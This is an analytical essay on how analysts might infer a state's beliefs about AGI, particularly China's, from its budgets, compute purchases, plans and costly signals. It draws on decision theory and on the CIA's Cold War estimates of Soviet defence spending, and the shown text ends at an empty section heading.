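# Inferring a State's AGI Beliefs from Its Computing Investment, Budgets and Plans

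## What does it mean for a state to believe in AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Few governments have said when they expect it or how much they think it would change, so analysts try to infer these beliefs from what states write, fund, build and buy. Most of this work concerns China because American policy has often assumed that China is racing to build AGI first. If that assumption is right, a slow American programme could be dangerous, but if it is wrong, the United States may be racing alone and perhaps giving China a reason to start.

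The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. All twelve members of the Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told the Reuters journalists Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI". Another, Michael Kuiken, was vaguer, telling Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". The Wire China judged in 2025 that Trump's officials seemed rather sceptical about AGI, though they still described AI as a zero-sum race. It also thought that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI at all.

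Helberg's sentence is a claim about what people in China believe and intend, so the quality of the country's AI models does not determine whether it is true. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate on the question between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, and limited both to "intent, not capability".

A country's companies can make a lot of progress towards AGI without anyone in charge having decided to pursue it, because automating programmers' work is profitable whatever one thinks about AGI. For example, MiniMax is a Chinese AI company that its peers regard as purely commercial, with no AGI ambitions. Yet in February 2026 it announced that AI was already generating 80% of its newly committed code, according to Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Many people in Silicon Valley would count that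 as a step towards AGI.

### Four beliefs under one name

"Believing in AGI" covers at least four expectations. A state might believe that AGI is possible to build. It might believe that AGI is near enough to affect the budgets officials are drawing up now. It might also expect AGI to be decisive, giving whoever has it first a lasting economic or military advantage. And it might think AGI is attainable for itself, given the chips, money, electricity and researchers it can get.

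Nobody can consistently think AGI is near, or within their own reach, while thinking it impossible. Otherwise the four beliefs can vary almost freely, and different combinations call for quite different behaviour. An all-out race makes most sense to a government that thinks AGI is possible, near, decisive and within its reach. Leaders who held the first three beliefs but thought AGI was out of their own reach would have good reason to spy, obstruct their rivals or ask for a treaty, and little reason to build. Leaders who thought it near and attainable but not decisive could let others make the early mistakes. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, sees something like this in Chinese companies. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that the Chinese labs regard themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment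 and security.

People in the field often lump the four together under the slang term "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines the term more carefully than most, as the belief that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible in principle and likely to emerge "within years rather than decades". The definition adds that this belief justifies large-scale investment. But whether a state should invest also depends on how much AGI would be worth to it and whether it could get AGI. The finance minister of a small country could be fully AGI-pilled and build nothing, because the country could never afford the hardware or because the minister expected to rent the finished product.

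Decisiveness is probably the part people most often assume without argument. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) sums up the American view as the belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields) wins everything. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, a version in which a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the US permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to accept. A state can also believe that AI is decisive without believing that AGI is. VandeHei describes both governments as agreeing that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and win the coming decades, and a planner could hold that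 view while expecting only very good software in every factory. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) attributes a similar goal to Chinese policymakers, that of using a general-purpose technology to speed up a wide range of industries and services.

China's planning documents are an example of treating AGI as possible but not near. A Five-Year Plan is China's main statement of national priorities, which officials then develop into plans for particular sectors. The 15th, released in March 2026, runs to 2030. Its drafters encourage researchers to explore paths towards AGI, using a Chinese term that can also mean merely "general-purpose AI". The annual Government Work Report, issued the same month, covers the year ahead and does not contain the term. Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists who commented on the plan in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), infers that Beijing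 regards AGI as a worthwhile goal for researchers but not a pressing one. This inference is reasonable but modest. Work reports are short and practical, and their drafters may leave out an item because they think it is remote or because they don't want to discuss it publicly.

How near AGI seems also depends on how demanding the definition is. The Commission's definition requires systems that surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. After visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs take AGI to mean something "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.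 An American official and a Chinese engineer who both sincerely say that AGI is five years away could therefore be expecting different things.

### Whose belief counts

Strictly speaking, only a state's officials can hold beliefs, and they disagree with one another. ChinaTalk ended its debate by saying that the question of whether China is racing to AGI "assumes a monolith where none exists". In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking that question to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. The wiki, "Way to AGI", belongs to a community that claims 8 million members. These hobbyists use "AGI" as a fashionable label for making money with chatbots. Of the 129 foreign sources the wiki's editors recommend, Qian counted three that deal explicitly with AGI, and much of the rest is about investment and the big technology companies.

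When American officials worry about a race, they are mainly thinking of Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the small body that runs China's Communist Party. Only these leaders could turn the whole state towards a single technology, and they are the people outsiders know least about. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks of AGI as a machine that senses and adapts to its physical and social surroundings, whereas a chatbot only processes data. Qian treats the briefing as a sign that AGI-minded scientists are gaining influence. That may be right, but only Zheng's opinions are on record, not his audience's. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" might threaten human survival. This is also uncertain evidence of what the leaders believe. *Trump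 on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that some may take the warning for the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Ministries turn leaders' phrases into programmes, which give some evidence of how officials understood those phrases. After the Politburo used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run), while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Either the ministry's officials did not think the Politburo was announcing a race, or they did but had only a small budget with which to respond.

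At lower levels of government, career incentives explain much of the investment in computing, and a mayor who opens a data centre may have no opinion about AGI. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders are assessed on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often regardless of demand.

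It is harder to infer a state's beliefs from state banks, state firms and state-backed institutes, because the state may fund them without sharing their ideas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2020 with government backing, openly pursues AGI under Zhu Songchun, a former researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents the institute as a flagship of the state's own pursuit of AGI, but government backing may not be enough to support that conclusion. Governments fund many lines of research in the hope that a few will work, and they do not adopt the convictions of everyone they fund.

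Private laboratories speak most freely about AGI, but they also disagree with one another. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, says, "Our destination is AGI." Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. The boundary between such companies and the state is also changing. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as now partly state-owned.

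Whose belief counts depends on the decision being predicted. The top leadership's beliefs matter for predicting a national mobilisation, in which the state orders chips and engineers into one project, and Liang's ambitions are weak evidence of that. The laboratories' beliefs may matter more than the Politburo's for predicting whether anyone in China will build AGI, with or without a mobilisation. The leadership and the laboratories also influence each other, which makes their beliefs hard to tell apart from outside. Qian finds that parts of the new Five-Year Plan closely follow language that Chinese AI scientists were already using. Scientists in state-backed laboratories justify AGI research in the vocabulary of "AI+", the government's programme for putting AI to work across the economy.

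### What analysts have to go on

Official texts are the easiest evidence to collect. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, against six in its 2021 predecessor, which shows how much more prominent AI in general has become but not whether AGI has. At best, an official text shows that its drafters accept an idea and want lower officials to act on it. This is decent evidence that they think AGI is possible, but much weaker evidence of when they expect it.

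A budget can at best reveal how a government ranks its aims, because money spent on one aim is not available for another. It can reveal where AGI ranks only if AGI has its own line. In January 2025, for example, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The money was to cover chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. Some announced sums are also targets. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national guidance fund, a kind of state investment fund meant to attract outside capital, and the announced size of such a fund is the amount it hopes to reach.

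Buildings are harder to fake. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, sits mostly in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers that need a lot of power and cooling. Training a leading model takes a great many chips working together, so the concentration of a country's compute matters as well as the amount. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and complains that they ended up scattered among small sites. One giant cluster would show that somebody wanted to train frontier models, but not what they expected those models to achieve.

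Purchases here are mainly of accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, legal limits on selling goods abroad, to keep the most advanced accelerators and the tools for making them out of China. China may therefore buy few accelerators because it can't get more, even if it wants them. At best, purchases show how much a buyer will pay or put up with to have compute now. Refusals to buy can be informative for the same reason. When Washington relaxed its controls on one Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Leaders who thought AGI was near and decisive would be giving up a lot by limiting imports, although they might still do it if they expected Washington to cut off the supply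 again.

The largest figures are for companies' capital spending, which is money that goes into long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Chan puts the 2026 plans of four American hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) at a combined $650 billion, while Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. These figures show at best what boards and investors expect to earn. To treat them as evidence of a government's belief, an analyst has to find a link between the government and the company, such as ownership, orders or subsidy. China has some of each. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argues in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese state does not tell firms which models to build, but uses procurement rules and cheap electricity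 to make it profitable to follow its preferences. A Chinese cloud company's spending is then partly a response to the government's hopes for AI and partly the company's own bet, and its published total does not separate the two.

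## When does spending reveal a belief?

Even if a government paid for all of its country's computing from its own budget, following a single decision by one committee, an analyst who knew the exact sum could not work out how likely the committee thought AGI was. This is a general problem in decision theory that also applies to spending on dams or vaccines.

Many economists prefer to infer what people want and believe from their choices rather than by asking them, a method called revealed preference. Bets are the simplest case. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that the method is attractive because it identifies beliefs a person is ready to act on. Analysts who trust China's budgets more than its speeches do so for much the same reason.

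But a bet reveals a belief only if the winnings are worth the same to the bettor whatever happens. Baccelli imagines someone trying to predict an election in a remote country by watching how a local expert bets. The expert is sure that one candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she had afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who relied on her bets would predict the wrong winner.

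### Why choices cannot separate beliefs from values

Economists describe the expert's utility as state-dependent, meaning that what a payoff is worth to her depends on the state of the world in which she receives it. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out exactly what goes wrong. Suppose a person gives probability μ(s) to each state of the world s, and u_s measures what a payoff is worth to her in that state. She ranks her options by expected utility, the sum over all states of μ(s) × u_s. Now take any other set of probabilities, μ̃(s), that gives every state at least some chance, and rescale her utility in each state to

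ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s.

Multiplying the new probability by the new utility gives the old product in every state, so the new pair ranks every option as the old one did. An analyst who had watched her choose between every possible pair of options still couldn't tell which probabilities were hers. If she thought an outcome half as likely but cared twice as much about payoffs in it, she would behave the same way. *The shape of incomplete preferences* says that such differences in the scale of utility have "exactly the same effects as beliefs".

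Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But perhaps she would enjoy money much more if he were well enough to share it. If an extra dollar would then be worth nine times as much to her, the same indifference means she gives him only a 50% chance.

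Decision theorists have known about this identification problem since at least 1961, when Jacques Drèze wrote about it. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the classic basis for deriving probabilities from choices, assumed that utility does not depend on the state of the world. He admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

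Several later methods do better, but they have limitations. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derived probabilities and utilities together, but their method requires evidence of what a person would choose if someone told her the probabilities. Karni and Mongin (2000) showed in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that a later system, which Karni and Schmeidler built with Karl Vind, does not guarantee a unique answer because it starts from an arbitrary set of probabilities. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must use evidence beyond choices. As a partial exception, Mononen proves in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that when people do not maximise expected utility, their choices often do determine both their beliefs and their values. An analyst would need a very rich record of choices to use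 this result, and nobody has one for a government.

Tsakas's own solution is to infer the wife's belief about her husband's recovery from her bets on a different question. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and his wife does not learn whether he got it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in whether he took the drug, so her bets on that question reflect what she believes. Suppose she bets as if the chance that he took it is 60% if he recovered and 20% if he did not. The overall chance is 50%, so her probability of recovery, q, has to satisfy 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5, which makes it 75%. The method requires the person to place bets, which the Politburo will not do for a foreign analyst. The analyst can at best look for decisions that depend on AGI and little else.

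### Governments that spend the same

A budget is poorer evidence than a full record of bets because it is only one number. Imagine a government that chooses its spending on compute, x, to maximise

(pV + B) ln(1 + x) − cx.

Here p is the probability it gives to AGI, V is what AGI would be worth to it, B is the value of ordinary AI in factories, offices and weapons, and c is the cost of a unit of compute. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, since the hundredth data centre adds less than the first. One more unit brings in (pV + B)/(1 + x) and costs c, so the government goes on buying until the two are equal, at

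x = (pV + B)/c − 1.

With c = 2, three governments with very different opinions arrive at the same budget.

| Government | p | V | B | pV + B | Spending x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The convert | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| The gambler | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| The industrialist | 0 | any | 20 | 20 | 9 |

The convert thinks AGI is as likely as not and would gain moderately from it. The gambler thinks AGI is unlikely but would gain enormously from it. The industrialist gives AGI no chance and wants the chips for factories. Even an analyst who knew c and the rate of diminishing returns could work out from the figure of 9 only that pV + B is 20, not the separate values of p, V and B.

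A government could also be a fatalist, with p = 0.9, V = 0 and B = 20. It is nearly sure that AGI is coming but expects the Americans to get there first whatever it does, so the prospect of AGI adds nothing to the value of its own chips. Like Baccelli's election expert, it has a belief that its stakes conceal. It also spends 9, so an analyst looking at its budget would mistake it for the industrialist. V therefore has to cover both how decisive a government thinks AGI would be and whether it thinks AGI is within its reach.

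A state that invests in computing for ordinary industrial reasons can look like one that believes in AGI, because both need the same hardware. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with civilian and military AI. Foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, have so many uses that it is hard for one state to tell why another is developing them.

Now suppose that a foreign supplier refuses to sell any government more than 4 units. All four governments buy 4, and so does a zealot with p = 0.9, V = 100 and B = 10, which would otherwise buy 49. An analyst who sees a purchase of 4 can conclude only that pV + B is at least 10, so she can no longer tell the zealot from the industrialist or any of the others.

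Prices would recover some of this information. At the ceiling, one more unit is worth 20/5 = 4 to the convert, the gambler, the industrialist and the fatalist, and 100/5 = 20 to the zealot, while the official price is 2. The price smugglers can charge is therefore a better guide than the quantity a country has bought, but it still reflects only the total, pV + B.

American export controls limit how much computing power China can buy, although analysts disagree about how tightly. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer says that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they had the chips. The sceptic replies that the bottleneck is belief in AGI, because China already has enough chips for several such clusters. If the sceptic is right about the chips, export controls do not explain why the clusters have not been built. The reason could be a lack of belief in AGI, or it could be that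 hundreds of organisations own the chips and nobody can take them away.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Spending can still be evidence of what a state believes without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the spending if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update, an analyst multiplies her earlier odds for the hypothesis by this ratio.

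Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that a country's leaders expect AGI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that they have sharply increased spending on AI. She thinks there is a 90% chance that leaders who expected AGI would do this, and an 80% chance that leaders who didn't would do it too, because ordinary AI is also attractive. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so her probability rises only to 22%. If she had instead learnt that the government had moved most of the country's best chips to one site, she might have put the chances at 60% for leaders who expected AGI and 10% for those who didn't. The likelihood ratio would then be 6, and her probability would rise from 20% to 60%.

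The size of the budget does not enter this calculation. If leaders who don't expect AGI would also have spent a trillion yuan, the spending should hardly change anyone's mind. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) describes the extreme case, an act that costs nothing. States with good and bad intentions can take such an act equally easily, so an observer can't use it to distinguish between them, and its likelihood ratio is 1. An expensive act can also have a ratio of 1 if both kinds of state would gladly pay for it.

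Missing evidence also has a ratio. If the analyst finds there is no giant site, she multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.9, which lowers her probability from 20% to 10%. But if she knows that the country could hardly have found enough chips for such a site, its absence tells her much less. Leaders who expected AGI would then fail to build it perhaps 95% of the time and other leaders 99% of the time, so her probability would fall only to about 19%.

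All these percentages are invented, and real ones would also be guesses. The hardest to guess is usually how often a government that did not believe in AGI would have done the same thing, because governments have many other reasons to buy computers. She also cannot simply multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence together if they have a common cause, such as a single subsidy.

### What a believer would do differently

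To tell the convert from the industrialist, an analyst needs choices on which the prospect of AGI and the value of ordinary AI pull apart. One such choice is where to put the chips, since a leading model needs them concentrated for training, while much ordinary AI runs perfectly well on smaller sites near its users. If concentrated chips, y, were useful only for AGI and scattered chips, z, only for ordinary AI, the government would maximise

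pV ln(1 + y) + B ln(1 + z) − c(y + z).

The convert and the gambler would each buy 4 concentrated units and 4 scattered ones, while the industrialist would buy 9 scattered units and no concentrated ones. On these assumptions, an analyst with satellite photographs could immediately tell the industrialist from the other two.

Companies also use big clusters to train models that they sell to office workers, so a cluster is weak evidence of a state's belief about AGI unless it is larger than any foreseeable product could justify. A government might also want a big cluster for prestige, or because one province has all the spare electricity.

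The test can also miss a state that believes in AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that scaling up models may not be the only route to AGI, or even the most viable one, and that Chinese organisations may have others. If the Politburo agreed with Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed it in 2025, that AGI has to sense and adapt to its surroundings, it might fund robotics and neuroscience without spending more on chips.

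Paying heavily for speed is the best evidence about when a state expects AGI. A buyer that wants computing to improve its factories loses a year of those improvements if delivery is a year late. For a government that expects AGI in three years and thinks the first country to get it will win everything, the same delay could mean losing the whole prize. It would pay double for early delivery, or put up temporary power plants instead of waiting for the grid. But buyers may also pay for speed because they expect to lose access to supply. A Chinese company that thinks the United States is about to tighten its export controls will pay extra to get its chips this year, whatever it thinks of AGI. Local officials with targets to meet before their next promotion also have a reason to pay for speed.

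When a state deliberately slows AI down, that is some evidence against a belief in AGI, but weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. The sceptic takes this as a sign that Beijing was willing to slow AI down for social stability. But the licence was for public release, and a government could be strict about what the public may use while pushing its laboratories to move quickly.

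A state that believed in AGI might also keep funding a laboratory that had no customers and no plans to find any, because the return it hoped for was AGI. How strongly such funding suggests belief depends on who provides it. Chinese local governments often build with little regard for revenue, so another empty data centre in a provincial town would be weak evidence. The same disregard would be much stronger evidence in a lender that normally worries about being repaid. ChinaTalk's sceptic describes China's state banks as notoriously risk-averse and fond of mature technologies. If one of them made a huge unsecured loan to a company whose only plan was to build AGI, habit would be an unlikely explanation, although the bank might have been ordered to support a national champion.

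A government shows most clearly how much it wants something when it cuts other priorities to get it. In the model, giving up something valuable raises c, the cost of each unit. A government that buys 9 units at a cost of 2 each must value them at pV + B = 20, but if it still buys 9 when each costs 6, the total must be 60. China made such sacrifices in the Mao era, when it was very poor but concentrated scarce money and scientists on nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite under its "two bombs, one satellite" programme. According to ChinaTalk, Xi talks about this kind of mobilisation in the abstract but had not directed it at AGI by early 2025. This test is limited because a large total can come from B alone. ChinaTalk's believer cites the $47 billion third round of the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor investment fund, as proof that China is fully committed to AGI. The sceptic answers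 that narrower economic or military concerns could justify the same sum. The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument, because a country that cannot buy foreign chips has good reason to make its own even if AGI is impossible.

Unusual secrecy is the hardest sign to interpret. A government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power might stop its laboratories from publishing, restrict scientists' travel and keep its best models at home. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses this alongside a speech in which Xi praised openness but also called for AI to remain under human control. Regulators might well want such limits if they thought these models would soon be decisive. But they might also be worried about misuse or about foreign competitors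 copying the models, and either worry would make sense for AI far short of AGI.

Analysts who suspect a secret programme may also be tempted to count missing evidence in favour of their theory. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a vast military complex near the capital may conceal a data centre for AGI. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would try to conceal it. That is true, but it doesn't make the lack of evidence support the theory. If a hidden programme would leave no visible trace 90% of the time, and a country without one would leave none 100% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. With any sensible numbers, an unsuccessful search makes the theory slightly less likely or, at best, leaves its probability unchanged.

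All of these tests could miss a government's belief in AGI even if the government hides nothing. Qian describes a Chinese hope of building AGI through self-improvement "without looking like it". If AI systems that write commercial software can also speed up AI research, a believer's spending may look just like the industrialist's.

Even when they work, most of the tests only separate pV from B and can't distinguish the convert from the gambler. An analyst could tell those two apart by how their spending responds to news. If a scientific result raises p by 0.1 and changes nothing else, spending rises by 0.1V/c, which is 1 unit for the convert and 5 for the gambler. But news about AI seldom changes only one thing. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 may have made Chinese officials think AGI was nearer, and it certainly made chatbots seem more useful. ChinaTalk noted that much of the response went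 into applications, with DeepSeek's models added to products ranging from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners. A rise in B alone would explain that focus on applications.

### Signals, indices and sunk costs

Students of international politics have a similar problem, since states have reasons to lie about whether they will fight. As Snyder recounts in *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are behaviour that would take too much sacrifice to fake or is too much a part of what the actor is. A speech about AGI is a signal, while moving a country's best engineers from its missile programme to AI would be an index.

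Most chip purchases are not meant as messages, which makes them better evidence than speeches. CSET notes, in its work on costly signals in AI, that not all signals are intentional. But Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and a government that knows foreigners are counting its chips or data centres has a reason to make the total look larger or smaller than it is.

An index also works only for an observer with the right theory. In Yarhi-Milo's example, observers will read riots in a rival country as a sign of coming aggression only if they think that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens. Similarly, a giant cluster is an index of AGI belief only if the leaders who paid for it think that scale leads to AGI. Americans who hold this view may be too quick to assume that Chinese leaders share it.

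James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways that costs can make a signal believable. Sinking costs means incurring them immediately, as when a state mobilises troops. Tying hands means arranging to suffer later if one backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat. An observer learns something from a sunk cost only if a sincere state is more willing to incur it than a bluffing one.

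*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a case in which this condition fails. In it, the United States is about to gain overwhelming power from AI and needs to convince its rivals that it would not use that power to destroy them. Spending money on the message would not work, because an aggressive America would spend at least as readily as a restrained one. It would have even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready. Spending on AI often fails to reveal a belief even when no one is trying to deceive, because a state that expects AGI and a state that only wants to build up its industry both want the data centre.

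Announced spending reveals little about what a state believes. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs are paid now but can be partly recovered later, depending on what the state does. Quek points out that when the United States announces a nuclear base abroad, it has only promised to pay instalments, which it might later stop paying. It sinks costs only when it starts to build. The Bank of China made the same kind of promise when it announced its trillion yuan. In Quek's experiments, sunk and instalment costs made a threat more credible only when they were large. However, the experiments tested what persuades people, and people can be wrongly persuaded by a large number.

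A finished data centre is better evidence because somebody has paid for it. But owners can rent out their data centres, so they may recover much of the money even if AGI never comes. Quek calls this kind of cost reducible. Owners can reduce it in the same way whether or not they expect AGI, so the spending reveals little about whether they do.

Spending comes closest to revealing a belief in AGI when a government would mostly waste the money if it were wrong. One example is a huge training run with no planned product, because the electricity and chip time cannot be recovered. Another is preparation for the consequences of AGI. Like the insurance policy in Tsakas's example, a programme to control machines smarter than their makers is useful mainly if such machines arrive. ChinaTalk's believer makes a similar argument that nobody who doubted transformative AI would have reason to worry about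 existential risk. Even so, spending on preparation would not reveal p, because a government that thought AGI very unlikely might still insure against it if it expected the harm to be great enough. Much safety research is also useful for ordinary AI. For example, CSET lists investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, among the costs that a developer can recover over time.

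All of this evidence is also somewhat out of date by the time anyone sees it. Patell and Guest warn that a state's aims can change, either because new people take over or because the same people change their minds. Large data centres take years to plan and build, so one that opens in 2028 will be evidence of what officials thought when they approved it. By the time it opens, they may have changed their minds about AGI or lost their jobs.

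## How well have past analysts read intentions from budgets?

In 1951 Max Millikan, the first head of economic research at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), listed five purposes for studying the Soviet economy. One was to help in "divining the intentions of potential enemies", on the theory that their economic behaviour was likely to reveal them. The agency tried to do this for the next forty years. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, by Noren, a former insider, describes how well it did.

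An early attempt went well. When Georgi Malenkov became Soviet premier after Stalin's death in 1953, he promised more for consumers, and officials in Washington wondered whether he meant it. The CIA concluded that he did and predicted that defence spending would grow much more slowly. By the agency's own estimates, spending fell. But the analysts were checking a policy that the Soviet leaders had announced, and they had much more trouble when the leaders announced nothing.

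### Pricing another country's army

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union published a defence budget of 17 or 18 billion roubles every year, which in 1980 came to less than 3% of national output. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this budget "a transparent lie". The CIA ignored the published figures and worked out the cost of the Soviet armed forces item by item, using what it called the building-block method.

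Analysts used satellite photographs, intercepted communications and other intelligence to estimate how many soldiers, tanks, missiles and so on the Soviet Union had or used in a given year. They then estimated what each would have cost in the United States and added up the dollar costs. The total was what it would have cost to raise and equip an identical force there, and the CIA warned in 1977 that it did not measure what the Soviets actually spent. To estimate Soviet spending in roubles, the analysts used Soviet prices where they knew them and converted the other dollar costs using an estimated ratio between rouble and dollar costs. Finally, they divided the rouble total by Soviet gross national product (GNP), roughly the value of everything the country produced in a year, to get the "burden" of defence. The CIA had to estimate GNP as well, because Soviet economic statistics were unreliable.

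The CIA's dollar estimates were useful for comparing the size of Soviet and American forces, but they were a poor guide to how much the Soviet leaders were giving up for defence. The CIA put the dollar cost of Soviet defence in 1983 at $235 billion, against $204 billion for the United States. The Soviet figure counted conscripts at American pay rates, although the Soviet army paid them much less than civilian workers earned, so it did not show what the Soviet government actually spent.

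An invented example shows how much the estimated military burden depends on the conversion to roubles. Suppose a country buys 1,000 tanks a year, keeps 100,000 conscripts and has a national output of 10 billion roubles. At American prices of $1 million a tank and $20,000 a soldier, its forces cost $3 billion. If analysts believe that a tank costs 500,000 roubles there and a conscript 1,000, they get 600 million roubles, or 6% of output. If they then learn that a tank really costs 1.1 million roubles, their estimate doubles to 1.2 billion, or 12% of output, although the country's forces and their dollar cost haven't changed.

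In May 1976, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion, and its estimate of defence's share of GNP from under 8% to between 11% and 13%. According to Noren, about 90% of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The analysts had not found many more weapons, and they did not change their view of the strength of Soviet forces.

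Some readers took the higher burden as a sign of greater resolve, since a government that devotes an eighth of its economy to arms looks more determined than one that devotes a fourteenth. Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, similarly attributed two decades of growth in the military budget, as the economy slowed, more to the leaders' own priorities than to any foreign threat. Others took the higher burden as a sign of inefficiency, because if the same weapons cost nearly twice as much as anyone had thought, Soviet arms factories were much worse at making them and the country had less to spare for an arms race. William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's fiercest critics, thought that the Soviet economy was already at its limit, so arms control was a favour to Moscow. Harrison notes that another critic, Steven Rosefielde, arrived at figures close to Lee's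 and concluded that the United States was not preparing enough for war.

The factories could have been inefficient and the leaders also determined, but a high cost is evidence of determination only if the leaders knew about it. The US Department of Defense (1975) had already put the burden at 10% to 20% of GNP, and complained that analysts were neglecting how Soviet decision-makers perceived the cost. Soviet planners worked with official prices that often differed from real costs, so the Politburo may not have had a clear idea of what the economy was giving up either.

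Nobody has even settled how much the Soviet Union spent on defence. In March 1989 the Soviet defence minister was still claiming 3% of GNP, but in May Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. American intelligence agencies kept their much higher estimate. Harrison's comparison of estimates for 1980 shows how far apart the figures remained.

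| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (high) | 107 | 17.3% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet government, on the basis it adopted in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Soviet government at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

Harrison also examined what seems to be a secret Soviet report from 1981. A British economist received a photocopy of it ten years later. The report's figures are higher than any of these, but Harrison cannot be sure it is genuine.

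### The slowdown nobody noticed

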